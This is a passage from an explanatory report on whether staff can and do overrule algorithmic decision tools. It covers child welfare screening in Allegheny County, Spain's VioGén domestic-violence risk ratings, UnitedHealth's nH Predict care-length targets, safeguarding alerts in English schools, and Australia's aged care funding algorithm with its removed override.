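These complaints are partly right, but a worker could say "it puts too much weight on the past" about almost any high score, so that objection cannot help identify which scores are wrong. The researchers describe the workers as rationalising their disagreements, which suggests that at least some of the reasons came after the decision. Such a reason may still be a good one, but it is not evidence that the worker had spotted an error.

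One Allegheny screener's explanation shows how hard it can be to judge a reason. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from GroupLens, the research group behind the disparity study, reports that the screener checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The screener said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

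Many people would find it fair to ignore old convictions, and doing so may well have reduced the racial gap. But whether an old prison term helps to predict harm depends on patterns across thousands of families, which a statistical model is better placed to detect than one screener. The screener has a stronger case on the separate question of whether the county should hold a ten-year-old sentence against a parent at all. An override can rest on that kind of judgement, but the person making it should say so, and preferably not present it as a forecast.

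### The tool today

The county still uses the tool. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) describes it as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists the tool's aims as missing fewer children who may come to harm, intruding on fewer families who pose little risk, and making screeners more consistent in how they use data. It adds that screeners always keep their discretion.

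The website says that the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". Rittenhouse and colleagues specify that the current model predicts a court-ordered removal from home within two years if the county investigates, and that it no longer predicts new reports. A screener who took the website's wording literally could conclude from a low score that the child is safe.

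The model has changed several times since the fault. The latest version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe dates from July 2019. For most reports, the screener still sees a number. If the score is among the highest and the family includes a child of 16 or under, a "High Risk Protocol" notice replaces the number, and the screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval not to investigate. If the score is low and the family has only older children, a "Low Risk Protocol" notice recommends taking no further action. The county has changed the cut-offs over time.

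The two notices work differently. A screener needs no special approval to investigate a low-risk case, so the extra step applies only to doing less than the tool recommends. That is reasonable if the county fears missed cases more than false alarms. But it also makes wrongly high labels harder to override, and the screeners in the 2016 and 2017 evidence coped less well with those than with scores that were too low. Those screeners had also all learned the job without a score, which is presumably true of far fewer screeners now, ten years after the launch.

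## Why might a power to overrule go unused?

In Allegheny County, screeners often overruled the tool's recommendations, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Spanish police can overrule the software that rates the danger to women who report a violent partner, but they hardly ever do. Staff may not overrule a system because they trust it more than their own judgement, because they could lose their job for overruling it, or because they have no time to look for a reason to. Spanish police have complained about their workload, though these causes often overlap.

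### How VioGén rates a case

VioGén is a web application that Spain's Interior Ministry launched in July 2007, and police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. One of the most detailed outside accounts is *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas had no access to VioGén's data and worked from published research, court statistics, interviews with 31 women and a survey of seven lawyers.

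When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire, marking each of 35 indicators as present or not present. The indicators include whether the attacks or threats have escalated in the last six months and whether she has told the man she wants to leave him. The officer should also draw on documents, witnesses and other agencies' records.

The software multiplies each answer by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into one of five levels. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe it as an actuarial tool built with classical statistics, not as AI. The designers of an earlier version collected 3,907 cases that women reported in autumn 2015, and used 60% to build the model and the other 40% to test it. They gave extra weight to 13 indicators linked to homicide, such as death threats and the woman's belief that the man may kill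 her.

The table combines that version's cut-offs, the timetable for follow-up assessments under the 2019 rules, and the share of active cases at each level in 2021.

| Level | Total score (earlier version) | Next assessment | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.353 | no fixed interval given | 45.30% |
| Low | up to 21.886 | within 60 days | 41.82% |
| Medium | up to 34.715 | within 30 days | 12.02% |
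| High | up to 45.284 | within 7 days | 0.83% |
| Extreme | above 45.284 | within 72 hours | 0.02% |

The designers set the lowest cut-off so that few women in danger would fall below it, even if that meant more false alarms. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the protection the police could provide. A "low" rating therefore partly reflects how many officers are available.

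The level largely determines what happens next. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores. For women with the highest scores, they may provide an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard the woman's home. Prosecutors and judges also receive the forms and scores.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

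Eticas reports that officers kept the software's rating in 95% of cases, a figure it took from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The figure therefore predates the questionnaire police were using when Eticas wrote. In one passage, Eticas gives it as 95% of officers, which would be a different finding.

Officials also told the New York Times, in an investigation that The Star republished in 2024, that police accept the score about 95% of the time. The officials may have counted again or repeated the old number. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the same percentage but cites Eticas, so it is not a third measurement.

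Eticas and Martinez and colleagues agree that, under the rules before 2025, an officer could raise a woman's rating but not lower it. This protected women from officers who did not believe them. It also means that the 95% figure mainly reflects how rarely officers raised a rating, and may include many cases where the officer thought the rating was too high.

Even that doesn't prove deference, since careful officers with a good tool would also agree with it most of the time. Officers also mark all 35 indicators before the rating appears. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can mark a doubtful indicator as present, and may then see no need to raise the rating. If officers do this often, the 95% figure understates how much judgement they use.

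Other evidence points more directly to deference. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza (2020), who observed that officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic added to their workload, even though a heavier workload does not make the rating more accurate.

The rating can influence judges too. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who was 26 and lived near Seville, went to the police after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to measure her risk adequately and to protect her.

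Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who worked on VioGén, argues that the tool helps when a young officer with little experience sees a woman late at night. That is a good reason to have the tool, but an inexperienced officer is also likely to find it hardest to explain why the tool is wrong.

Sanz Gallardo explains the deference as anchoring, in which the first value people see affects how they interpret everything after it. A single word such as "low" also makes a complicated situation look settled and comes with a ready-made set of police measures. The explanation is plausible, but the article does not test it on officers.

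### The killing of Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid while their four children were at home. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer entered the answers to VioGén's 35 questions, and the system rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection.

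Her husband spent that night in custody and was free the next day. A few days later Hemid obtained a restraining order. Her family and friends say he largely ignored it, moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. About seven weeks after the attack he stabbed Hemid, who was 32, to death and killed himself.

The police could have learned more before they accepted the rating. Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams, and administrators at the children's school had seen signs of trouble, but the police interviewed neither group. One police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. An exhausted woman may leave things out, and an indicator that the officer marks as not present adds nothing to the score, even if her answer was incomplete.

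This looks like deference, but the police have not released the assessment behind the score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answers were incomplete, the weights did not suit her situation, or an officer had doubts and left the level alone. The rating may also have discouraged people from acting later. Her brother-in-law, Jesús Melguizo, says he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low.

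In its reply to the New York Times, the Interior Ministry defended VioGén in general but did not address what went wrong in her case. It said that the government was the first to criticise itself when mistakes occurred, that homicide was too rare to predict accurately, and that VioGén had without question helped reduce violence against women. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 had been killed by a partner or former partner after an assessment. Repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%.

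That is a large fall, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from VioGén. Laws, police practice and women's willingness to report violence may all have changed over the same years. Eticas cites researchers who point out that it would be legally and ethically impossible to leave some women out of the system for comparison.

Other women also had difficult interviews. More than 80% of the women Eticas spoke to described problems with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. About a third said that nobody had told them their risk level, so they could not have challenged it. Eticas found these women through a survivors' network, and 31 people cannot represent everyone who reports violence.

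A woman the New York Times calls Luz repeatedly received low ratings because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell everything to the officers, some of whom knew her personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. An officer who noticed her fear could have raised her rating earlier, but only by treating her silence as a warning sign.

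### Why deaths do not give an error rate

The New York Times found risk scores for 98 women in a judicial agency's reports on women killed by partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as at negligible or low risk. It would be easy to conclude that the tool is wrong more than half the time. (Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247. The 247 are all the women killed since 2007 after an assessment, and the ministry declined to release their scores.)

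The 55 deaths show that a woman can be killed after receiving a low rating. Measuring how often low ratings are wrong would also require knowing how many women received one and came to no further harm. About 83% of the women with active cases in 2024 were in the two lowest levels. If that share had been constant, the other 17% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman rated medium or above would have been nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower.

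That calculation is rough. In 2015 the two lowest levels contained 94% of active cases, which would make the ratio more than twelve, and the 98 women may differ from the others who died. Still, the ratings appear to distinguish greater from lesser danger, even though most of the deaths were in the much larger low-rated group.

Protection also complicates the comparison. If police guard a woman with a high rating and nobody attacks her, the rating may look like a false alarm even if it led to the protection that saved her life. The ministry adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the one the police had assessed. VioGén's main score also predicts any new attack, not just homicide, and the separate homicide scale dates only from 2019.

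Repeat attacks are a better guide. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low have reported further harm. If those rates applied to the 2024 caseload of 92,000, about 6,000 to 11,000 women in the two lowest levels would report further harm. That estimate leaves out women who were harmed again but told nobody.

*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about VioGén by the system's developers, points out that statistics cannot settle how many missed cases to accept. It argues that police can accept more false alarms than a court could, because many police measures focus on the woman and do not restrict the accused man's rights. It calls a high rate of missed cases in the low-risk categories unacceptable.

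The book also tells professionals to treat the questionnaire as one part of a wider assessment. An officer who accepts a rating without looking further is not using VioGén as its developers recommend.

### What changed in 2025

Spain replaced the system's rules and software in 2025. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the part of the Interior Ministry responsible for policing, introduced VioGén 2 through *Instrucción 1/2025*. The order took effect on 30 June 2025 and replaced the 2019 protocol and five other instructions.

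The order collects rules for cases that seem especially likely to end in serious violence. These include cases where other women have already reported the man, and cases where police struggle to protect a woman because of her circumstances. VioGén 2 also has functions to identify cases that could become more violent or lethal, and to alert judges and prosecutors to them.

The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Police must also enter more information about her, and agencies can share information more easily. Some women receive a personal protection plan, though Eticas describes these plans as part of the 2019 version. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update, not a response to criticism.

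In 2021, 45% of active cases had the lowest label, so removing it affects a lot of women. The change may stop officers and judges from treating a woman as safe. But if she moves from "negligible" to "low" and nothing else changes, she is still near the bottom of the queue.

More complete answers could make the ratings more accurate and leave officers fewer errors to catch. None of this directly encourages an officer to disagree with the result. Sanz Gallardo expects the reform to give officers more room for judgement, but offers no figures on how they have behaved since. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests a more direct remedy of having people state their own decision before they see the system's.

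### A target of one per cent

In Spain, an officer who raised a woman's risk level mainly created more work. Staff at an American insurance business reportedly risked their jobs if they strayed too far from a prediction.

The prediction came from nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with records of earlier patients. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Insurers use it in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over.

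In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the tool predicted. An earlier target had allowed 3%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to the reporters, who relied on internal documents and former employees.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload, an employee with 50 such patients would have ten spare days to share among them. One woman who needed an extra fortnight after a bad fall would use more than that, and someone else would have to go home early to compensate. Staff under this kind of pressure might hardly ever disagree with the tool, even if they were formally free to.

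Such a target would also make the tool look accurate. If staff end payment on the predicted day, actual stays will match the predictions whether or not the patients had recovered, so an organisation that compared the two would learn nothing about what the patients needed.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says it uses the tool as a guide when telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This denial does not directly contradict the report about the target, because a doctor could sign every refusal while managers judge the staff who prepare the cases by how closely they follow the prediction.

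### What the court has and has not decided

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead claim concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and knew that the tool was often wrong. They also allege that it has a 90% error rate.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true and considers only whether the law could give them a remedy. The ruling therefore did not decide whether an algorithm refused anybody care.

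The 2026 order in the case concerned discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence, and the allegations about nH Predict were still unproven when the court made it. But discovery could produce better evidence about overrides than the complaint or the company's denial. Useful records would show how often staff asked for a longer stay than the tool predicted, how often they got it, and what happened to staff who asked repeatedly.

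### Why 90% of appeals is not 90% of decisions

The 90% figure comes from appeals. According to the complaint, patients who challenged a refusal won more than nine times out of ten, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed.

Suppose an insurer refuses further care to 10,000 patients, 20 of them appeal, and 18 win. The reversal rate is 90% among appeals and 0.18% among all refusals. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 refusals, so even if all 20 appeals were decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

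People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have the clearest cases, or a daughter with time to collect medical records. Many others may have equally good cases but be too ill to appeal, or unable to pay for a nursing home while they wait. The first group would make the reversal rate on appeal higher than the error rate across all decisions. Because of the second group, a low number of appeals doesn't show that errors are rare.

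In addition, nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, whereas an appeal determines whether the plan has to pay. A patient might win with a medical report that nobody had when the tool made its estimate. To measure the error rate, independent clinicians would have to examine a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody contested.

Still, if insurers reverse nearly every refusal that a patient contests, the original refusals need explaining. The appeal reviewers were willing to reach a different answer. The question for the litigation is whether the staff who made the original decisions could have done so without risking their jobs.

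Penalties for overruling a recommendation can be much milder than dismissal. In Allegheny County, for example, staff have to ask a supervisor before dropping a mandatory report. Agreeing is easier when staff have to justify only their disagreements.

### Alerts in English schools

A designated safeguarding lead in an English school may not have time to examine every alert from the school's monitoring software, even with no rating to defer to and no target to meet. An alert that nobody reads has no effect, even if it is right.

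The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated on 19 January 2026, are likely to add to these alerts. They cover products that use generative AI in schools and colleges, such as chatbots and personal tutors, but not monitoring software in general. Most of the requirements set out what suppliers are expected to do.

A product that pupils use should alert staff when someone searches for harmful content or discloses something that may indicate a safeguarding issue. The school must enter the safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, and the supplier should confirm them before the product goes live. High-risk alerts should reach that person within an agreed time.

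Under the standards, products should also detect distress. Possible signs include mentions of suicide, depression or anxiety; sudden increases in use at night; phrases such as "no one will help"; and repeated refusals to end a session. The product may direct the pupil to support or alert the safeguarding lead. It should also notify the lead of repeated disclosures that suggest emotional dependence on the product.

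Many of these signs have innocent explanations. A pupil may mention depression because she is writing an essay about it, or use the product at midnight because her homework is late. Under the standards, filtering should take account of a conversation's context, which should help. Reports should also be understandable to non-experts and not add too much to the workload of the staff who supervise pupils. But the standards set no limit on false alarms, so a supplier could meet them with a product that sends far more alerts than a school can check.

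Teachers get a power to overrule in one area, time limits. Products should impose limits that pupils cannot bypass but that teachers can override if they record a reason.

Measured false-alarm rates are scarce, especially for England. In Lawrence, Kansas, the school district used monitoring software called Gaggle. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that the software had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from pupils' homework. The officials may have dismissed some real concerns, and the figures don't count pupils in trouble whom the software missed. Results from one district are also weak evidence of how a different product would perform in an English school.

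English schools will be able to collect better figures during their regular reviews of filtering and monitoring. According to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, the 2026 edition of *Keeping children safe in education* requires schools to carry out these reviews at least once every academic year and to be able to show that they did. A senior leader carries out the review with support from the safeguarding lead and IT staff. Counting how many alerts led to any action would take little extra work.

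### How long 1,140 flags take

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the tool produced 1,140 flags, of which 160 were correct. Suppose those people are pupils, and a safeguarding lead spends 20 minutes on each flag, reading it, checking the pupil's file and speaking to a teacher. This takes 1,140 × 20 = 22,800 minutes, or 380 hours. English schools teach for about 190 days a year, so the lead spends about two hours on flags every school day. About 327 of the 380 hours go on false alarms.

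| Minutes per flag | Total hours | Time per school day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 190 | 1 hour |
| 20 | 380 | 2 hours |
| 40 | 760 | 4 hours |

A lead with only an hour a day could spend ten minutes on each flag, but would probably have to skip the conversation with the teacher. That conversation may be the only step that adds information the software did not have. The lead could instead spend 20 minutes on each of half the flags. If that half were chosen at random, about 80 at-risk pupils would have a correct flag that nobody read.

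No single lead is likely to look after 10,000 pupils. A school with 1,000 pupils and the same rates would have 114 flags a year, which would take 38 hours to check, or roughly one working week. The actual workload could be higher, because the example counts each pupil once, whereas software may send a new alert every time the same pupil types a worrying phrase. The 20 minutes per flag also cover only the check. When a flag is right, the lead still has to talk to the child, contact the family or make a referral, which can take many hours.

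Lack of time also has a different effect here than in Spain. An officer who accepts VioGén's rating leaves the woman with whatever protection that level provides. A school alert usually has no effect until someone acts on it, so an overworked lead who leaves it unread has in effect dismissed it. If most alerts are about homework, the lead may start dismissing them after a glance, which can look like confident professional judgement in the figures. False alarms also leave the lead less time for quiet pupils whom the software never flagged.

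The evidence on leads' workload is mostly descriptive. Safeguarding Network's *Are you being heard?* (2026) draws on the company's supervision sessions with safeguarding leads and deputies in 2025, and puts workload first among seven themes. It describes emotional exhaustion, isolation and pressure over decisions. Leads often have another senior job as well, and a growing number of primary heads do the role themselves. The report does not say how many hours leads work or how many alerts they receive. The company sells supervision to schools, so it has an interest in showing that leads need support.

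Schools Week's *Safeguarding pressures on designated leads is alarming* describes an earlier survey of more than 620 safeguarding leads and senior leaders in England, which covered monitoring more specifically. Respondents rated filtering and monitoring among the areas they found most challenging and where they were least effective, along with safeguarding training and keeping records up to date. A school-support business helped to run the survey, and the answers do not show whether the difficulty lay in the number of alerts, the technology or a lack of training.

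Extra hours would not help staff who need approval they cannot get. Safeguarding Network found that deputies often do much of the daily work without holding a senior post, and that some knew what they wanted to do but could not get it approved. Such a deputy may read an alert carefully, speak to the teacher and decide that the software has underestimated the danger, but still have to persuade a head who has seen only the alert.

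## What happens when staff are forbidden to overrule?

Since 1 November 2025, staff who assess older Australians for home care have had to accept the funding level that an algorithm calculates, even if they think it is wrong for the person they assessed. Unlike Spanish police officers, who could raise a rating, the Australian assessors can neither raise nor lower the level. The same applies to the assessment delegates, who formally make the decision.

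The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing uses the IAT for Support at Home, the national programme that pays for care in people's own homes.

### From an interview to a funding level

The assessor is typically a nurse or an allied health professional, such as a physiotherapist, who interviews the person at home or by phone. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 6* (2026), the assessor records health conditions, needs and carers, and uses validated tools, which are standard clinical tests such as the de Morton Mobility Index. The IAT contains 11 of these tools, and assessors use some only when a person meets certain criteria.

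Two algorithms then use the answers, as Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains. One determines whether the person qualifies for ongoing home support and at which of eight levels. The other puts the person in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the money.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and briefings released under freedom of information law, describes the funding calculation in three layers:

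1. what the person can and cannot do, such as washing or walking
2. how well their needs are already met, for example by a daughter who cooks
3. "compounding factors", which make one case more complex than another with similar abilities and support.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, formulas with weights fitted to past data. In October 2025 an official noted that the Rules did not specify these equations.

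HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the tool is rule-based and not AI. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls the algorithm rules-based. That fairly describes how it runs, but the third layer makes it partly a simple statistical model, and nobody could work out a person's level from the Rules alone.

The designers also had to choose what the tool should predict. *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) explains that experts looked at assessment answers and scored how much support each person would probably need. A better method would have been to follow people and see which services kept them well, but the article says there is no public evidence that anyone did this. The level is therefore closer to a prediction of the experts' scores than to a measure of what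 someone needs to live safely at home.

The assessor's opinion of the right level does not affect the result, and apparently neither does financial hardship. The department's draft answer on whether the calculation would allow for hardship listed the three layers and did not mention money. It is hard to say which other answers make no difference, because the department published little about the calculation until October 2026. Assessors still prepare the support plan and can approve some services within the limits that the result sets.

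The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level gives a person about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year too much or too little.

### How the override disappeared

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance promised assessors an override function, which the department removed before the tool went live.

The main test of the questionnaire took place while that plan was still under consideration. In a three-month trial that began in April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments, mainly to supply data for the new funding levels. The department then asked Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, whether the data were good enough. Taylor Fry mostly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly setting the funding, and it advised that any such system first run that way for a period.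 It said its opinion was limited in an important way by the possibility that a human would make the final decision. Its scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that human.

Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the depression scale and two incontinence scales with fewer than 3% of participants, probably because few people met the criteria. They had hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

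According to the released documents, the restriction on override dates from the last weeks before the launch. On 14 October 2025, officials agreed a note saying that decisions about funding levels had to follow the criteria in the Rules. A draft notice dated 16 October instructed assessors not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. On 19 October, officials were still exchanging example scenarios, and one warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department planned to publish the new manual and phone the assessment organisations on 31 October, the day before the tool took effect, and to brief their managers the following week.

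Officials gave a legal reason for the restriction, saying that section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow anyone to approve a different one. They also said that clients should get consistent and equitable outcomes. The department blacked out the legal advice and much of the internal discussion, so the documents do not show who first proposed the restriction or whether a minister approved it.

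The legal reason explains why an assessor could not depart from the result under those Rules, but not why the government wrote Rules without an override. Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal departments, later doubted that the government had thought this choice through. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his finding that the department did not understand important parts of its own legal framework when it wrote the Rules, and perhaps still did not.

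Liao reports that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override, and had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. This emerged at Senate estimates, the hearings where Australian senators question officials. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Both accounts can be true. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports Anderson's finding that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Nobody had tested what would happen to the people assessed if no human could correct the result.

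The software still has an override function. Assessors who give a written reason can use it to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts, but promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

### Reviews and complaints

An older person who disagrees with the level can ask the department to reconsider. Liao counts 989 requests between November 2025 and about early June 2026, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Liao calls this a nearly sixfold rise, but it compares about seven months with twelve, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. Some of the increase may reflect publicity or a larger number of assessments, so it is not a direct measure of decision quality.

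| Position in early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department kept its decision | 92 |
| Department changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
| Still open | 383 |
| Total | 989 |

Of the 224 requests that clearly ended in a ruling on the decision itself, 132 (59%) led to a change. As with the American insurance appeals, people who ask for a review are not typical, so this is not an error rate for the tool. The Rules presumably bind the reviewers too. If so, many of the changes came from correcting or updating the answers and running the same calculation again, rather than from finding faults in the algorithm.

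The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret. Some people may have received a satisfactory explanation, while others may have given up, died or moved into a care home.

The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people in disputes about aged care, said that requests for information and advocacy had risen by 50% in three months.

Individual accounts are more alarming than these totals, but they cannot show how common the problems are. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought extra support. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes people who were assessed as needing less support than they were already getting.

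The accounts of motor neurone disease did point to a pattern. The disease can progress within months, and according to Liao, the tool repeatedly failed to identify such cases as urgent. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people who have the disease. An assessor who could override the tool could have dealt with each of these patients individually, months before the government acted. The pathway does not cover people who are deteriorating just as fast from other illnesses.

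The algorithm did not create the long queues for care, although critics sometimes cite them as evidence against it. In October 2025, before the override ended, about 113,150 people were already waiting just for an assessment. The average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, and that more than 6,400 died while waiting for funding. The algorithm may have put some of those people in the wrong place in the queue.

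### The government's defence

The government mainly argues that people with similar abilities and circumstances should get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The department adds that money for aged care is limited. If assessors could raise levels freely, people with the most sympathetic assessors would get more, and others might wait longer. This is a serious concern with any fixed budget, but it may have mattered less in the last financial year. Head Topics cites an MP who says the government underspent by A$1.4 billion that year. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, blames the underspending on providers' lack of capacity.

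Rae also says the algorithm does not replace assessors. HelloCare (2026) quotes him telling Parliament that it "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". The department says assessors use clinical judgement when they conduct the interview, choose the tests and enter the answers.

If the result depends on an assessor's judgement about how well someone can bathe, two assessors can still give the same person different levels, which partly undermines the argument from consistency. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributed inappropriate results to what assessors had entered. That was probably true of some results, but an assessor who had entered everything correctly and still thought the level was wrong had nowhere to say so.

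The ban may also encourage assessors to adjust their answers. Suppose an assessor believes that a woman belongs at level 5 and the tool returns level 4. If she manages the stairs "with difficulty", the assessor could decide that she cannot manage them. The woman might get the right level, but the result would look accurate and the department would not see that the assessor had disagreed with the tool. There are no published figures on how often this happens.

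### What the Ombudsman investigated

When the investigation became public in April 2026, people disagreed about what it covered. HelloCare reported in *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) that the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the tool but not the tool itself. In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), MND Australia worried that an inquiry limited to complaints would miss the central problem. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described an investigation into the use of the tool. This description was the closest of the three to the report Anderson published on 26 October.

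He examined the law, the consultation, the public explanations and the department's supervision of assessment organisations, as well as individual complaints. But he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life says many of the outcomes were inappropriate, but this is not a measured rate.

Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. It had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated government scheme that claimed welfare debts many people did not owe. The first was for the government to give people plain-language explanations and a route to review, and to publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The second was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. In October 2025 an official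 said outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later Anderson called the tool a "technological black box", because the department had not explained publicly how answers turned into results. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use this to reproduce a result.

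The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it.

### The bill and the escalation pathway

The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change the result on clinical grounds, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to a reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong.

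The government chose a narrower remedy. In July 2026 it announced an escalation pathway, and CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) reported that clinical delegates would be able to refer complex cases to the department. At that point the government had not decided who would qualify or how long a review could take. In August, details emerged of a function for editing completed assessments. Assessors can change what goes into the system, as Liao explains, but the algorithm still determines the funding. Editing therefore helps when an answer is wrong or out of date, but not when every answer is right and the formula gives too little weight to one of them.

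According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, Anderson doubted that the July pathway was enough. On 16 October the government announced a further review route, probably the one for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

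In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations. The committee urged the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms during assessments. Assessors therefore still could not override them a year after the launch.

### Override, escalation and appeal compared

All three routes put a human between the algorithm and the final result, but they differ in who has to start the process and who waits while it runs.

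| | Who must act | How long it takes | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override at assessment (proposed) | The assessor or delegate | Potentially the same day | Hardly anyone; staff spend time writing a reason |
| Escalation | A clinical delegate, then the department | No time limit settled in July 2026 | The older person |
| Appeal | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days of the decision notice, then the department | 383 of 989 requests still open in early June 2026 | The older person |

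(There is also a correction procedure for errors, which a delegate must start within 42 days of the decision.)

Suppose the algorithm places a man one level too low, so that he loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 of care a year. If staff overrode it on the day of the assessment, he would lose nothing. If an escalation took 30 days, he would lose between about A$440 and A$1,640 of care, and if an appeal took 180 days, he would lose between about A$2,600 and A$9,900. Both waiting times are invented. Backdating the money would not replace the showers and meals he had missed.

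These losses begin when his funding starts. If he is still in the queue, the department may have time to correct his level before then. A mistake about his priority is more urgent, because he may already be waiting too long while he appeals.

An appeal also depends on the person least able to manage it. He has to understand that the level is wrong, often without knowing how his answers produced it, and write to the department within four weeks, even though the assessor may have known it was wrong on the first day. An escalation at least lets a professional start the process, which is an improvement for someone with dementia or no family.

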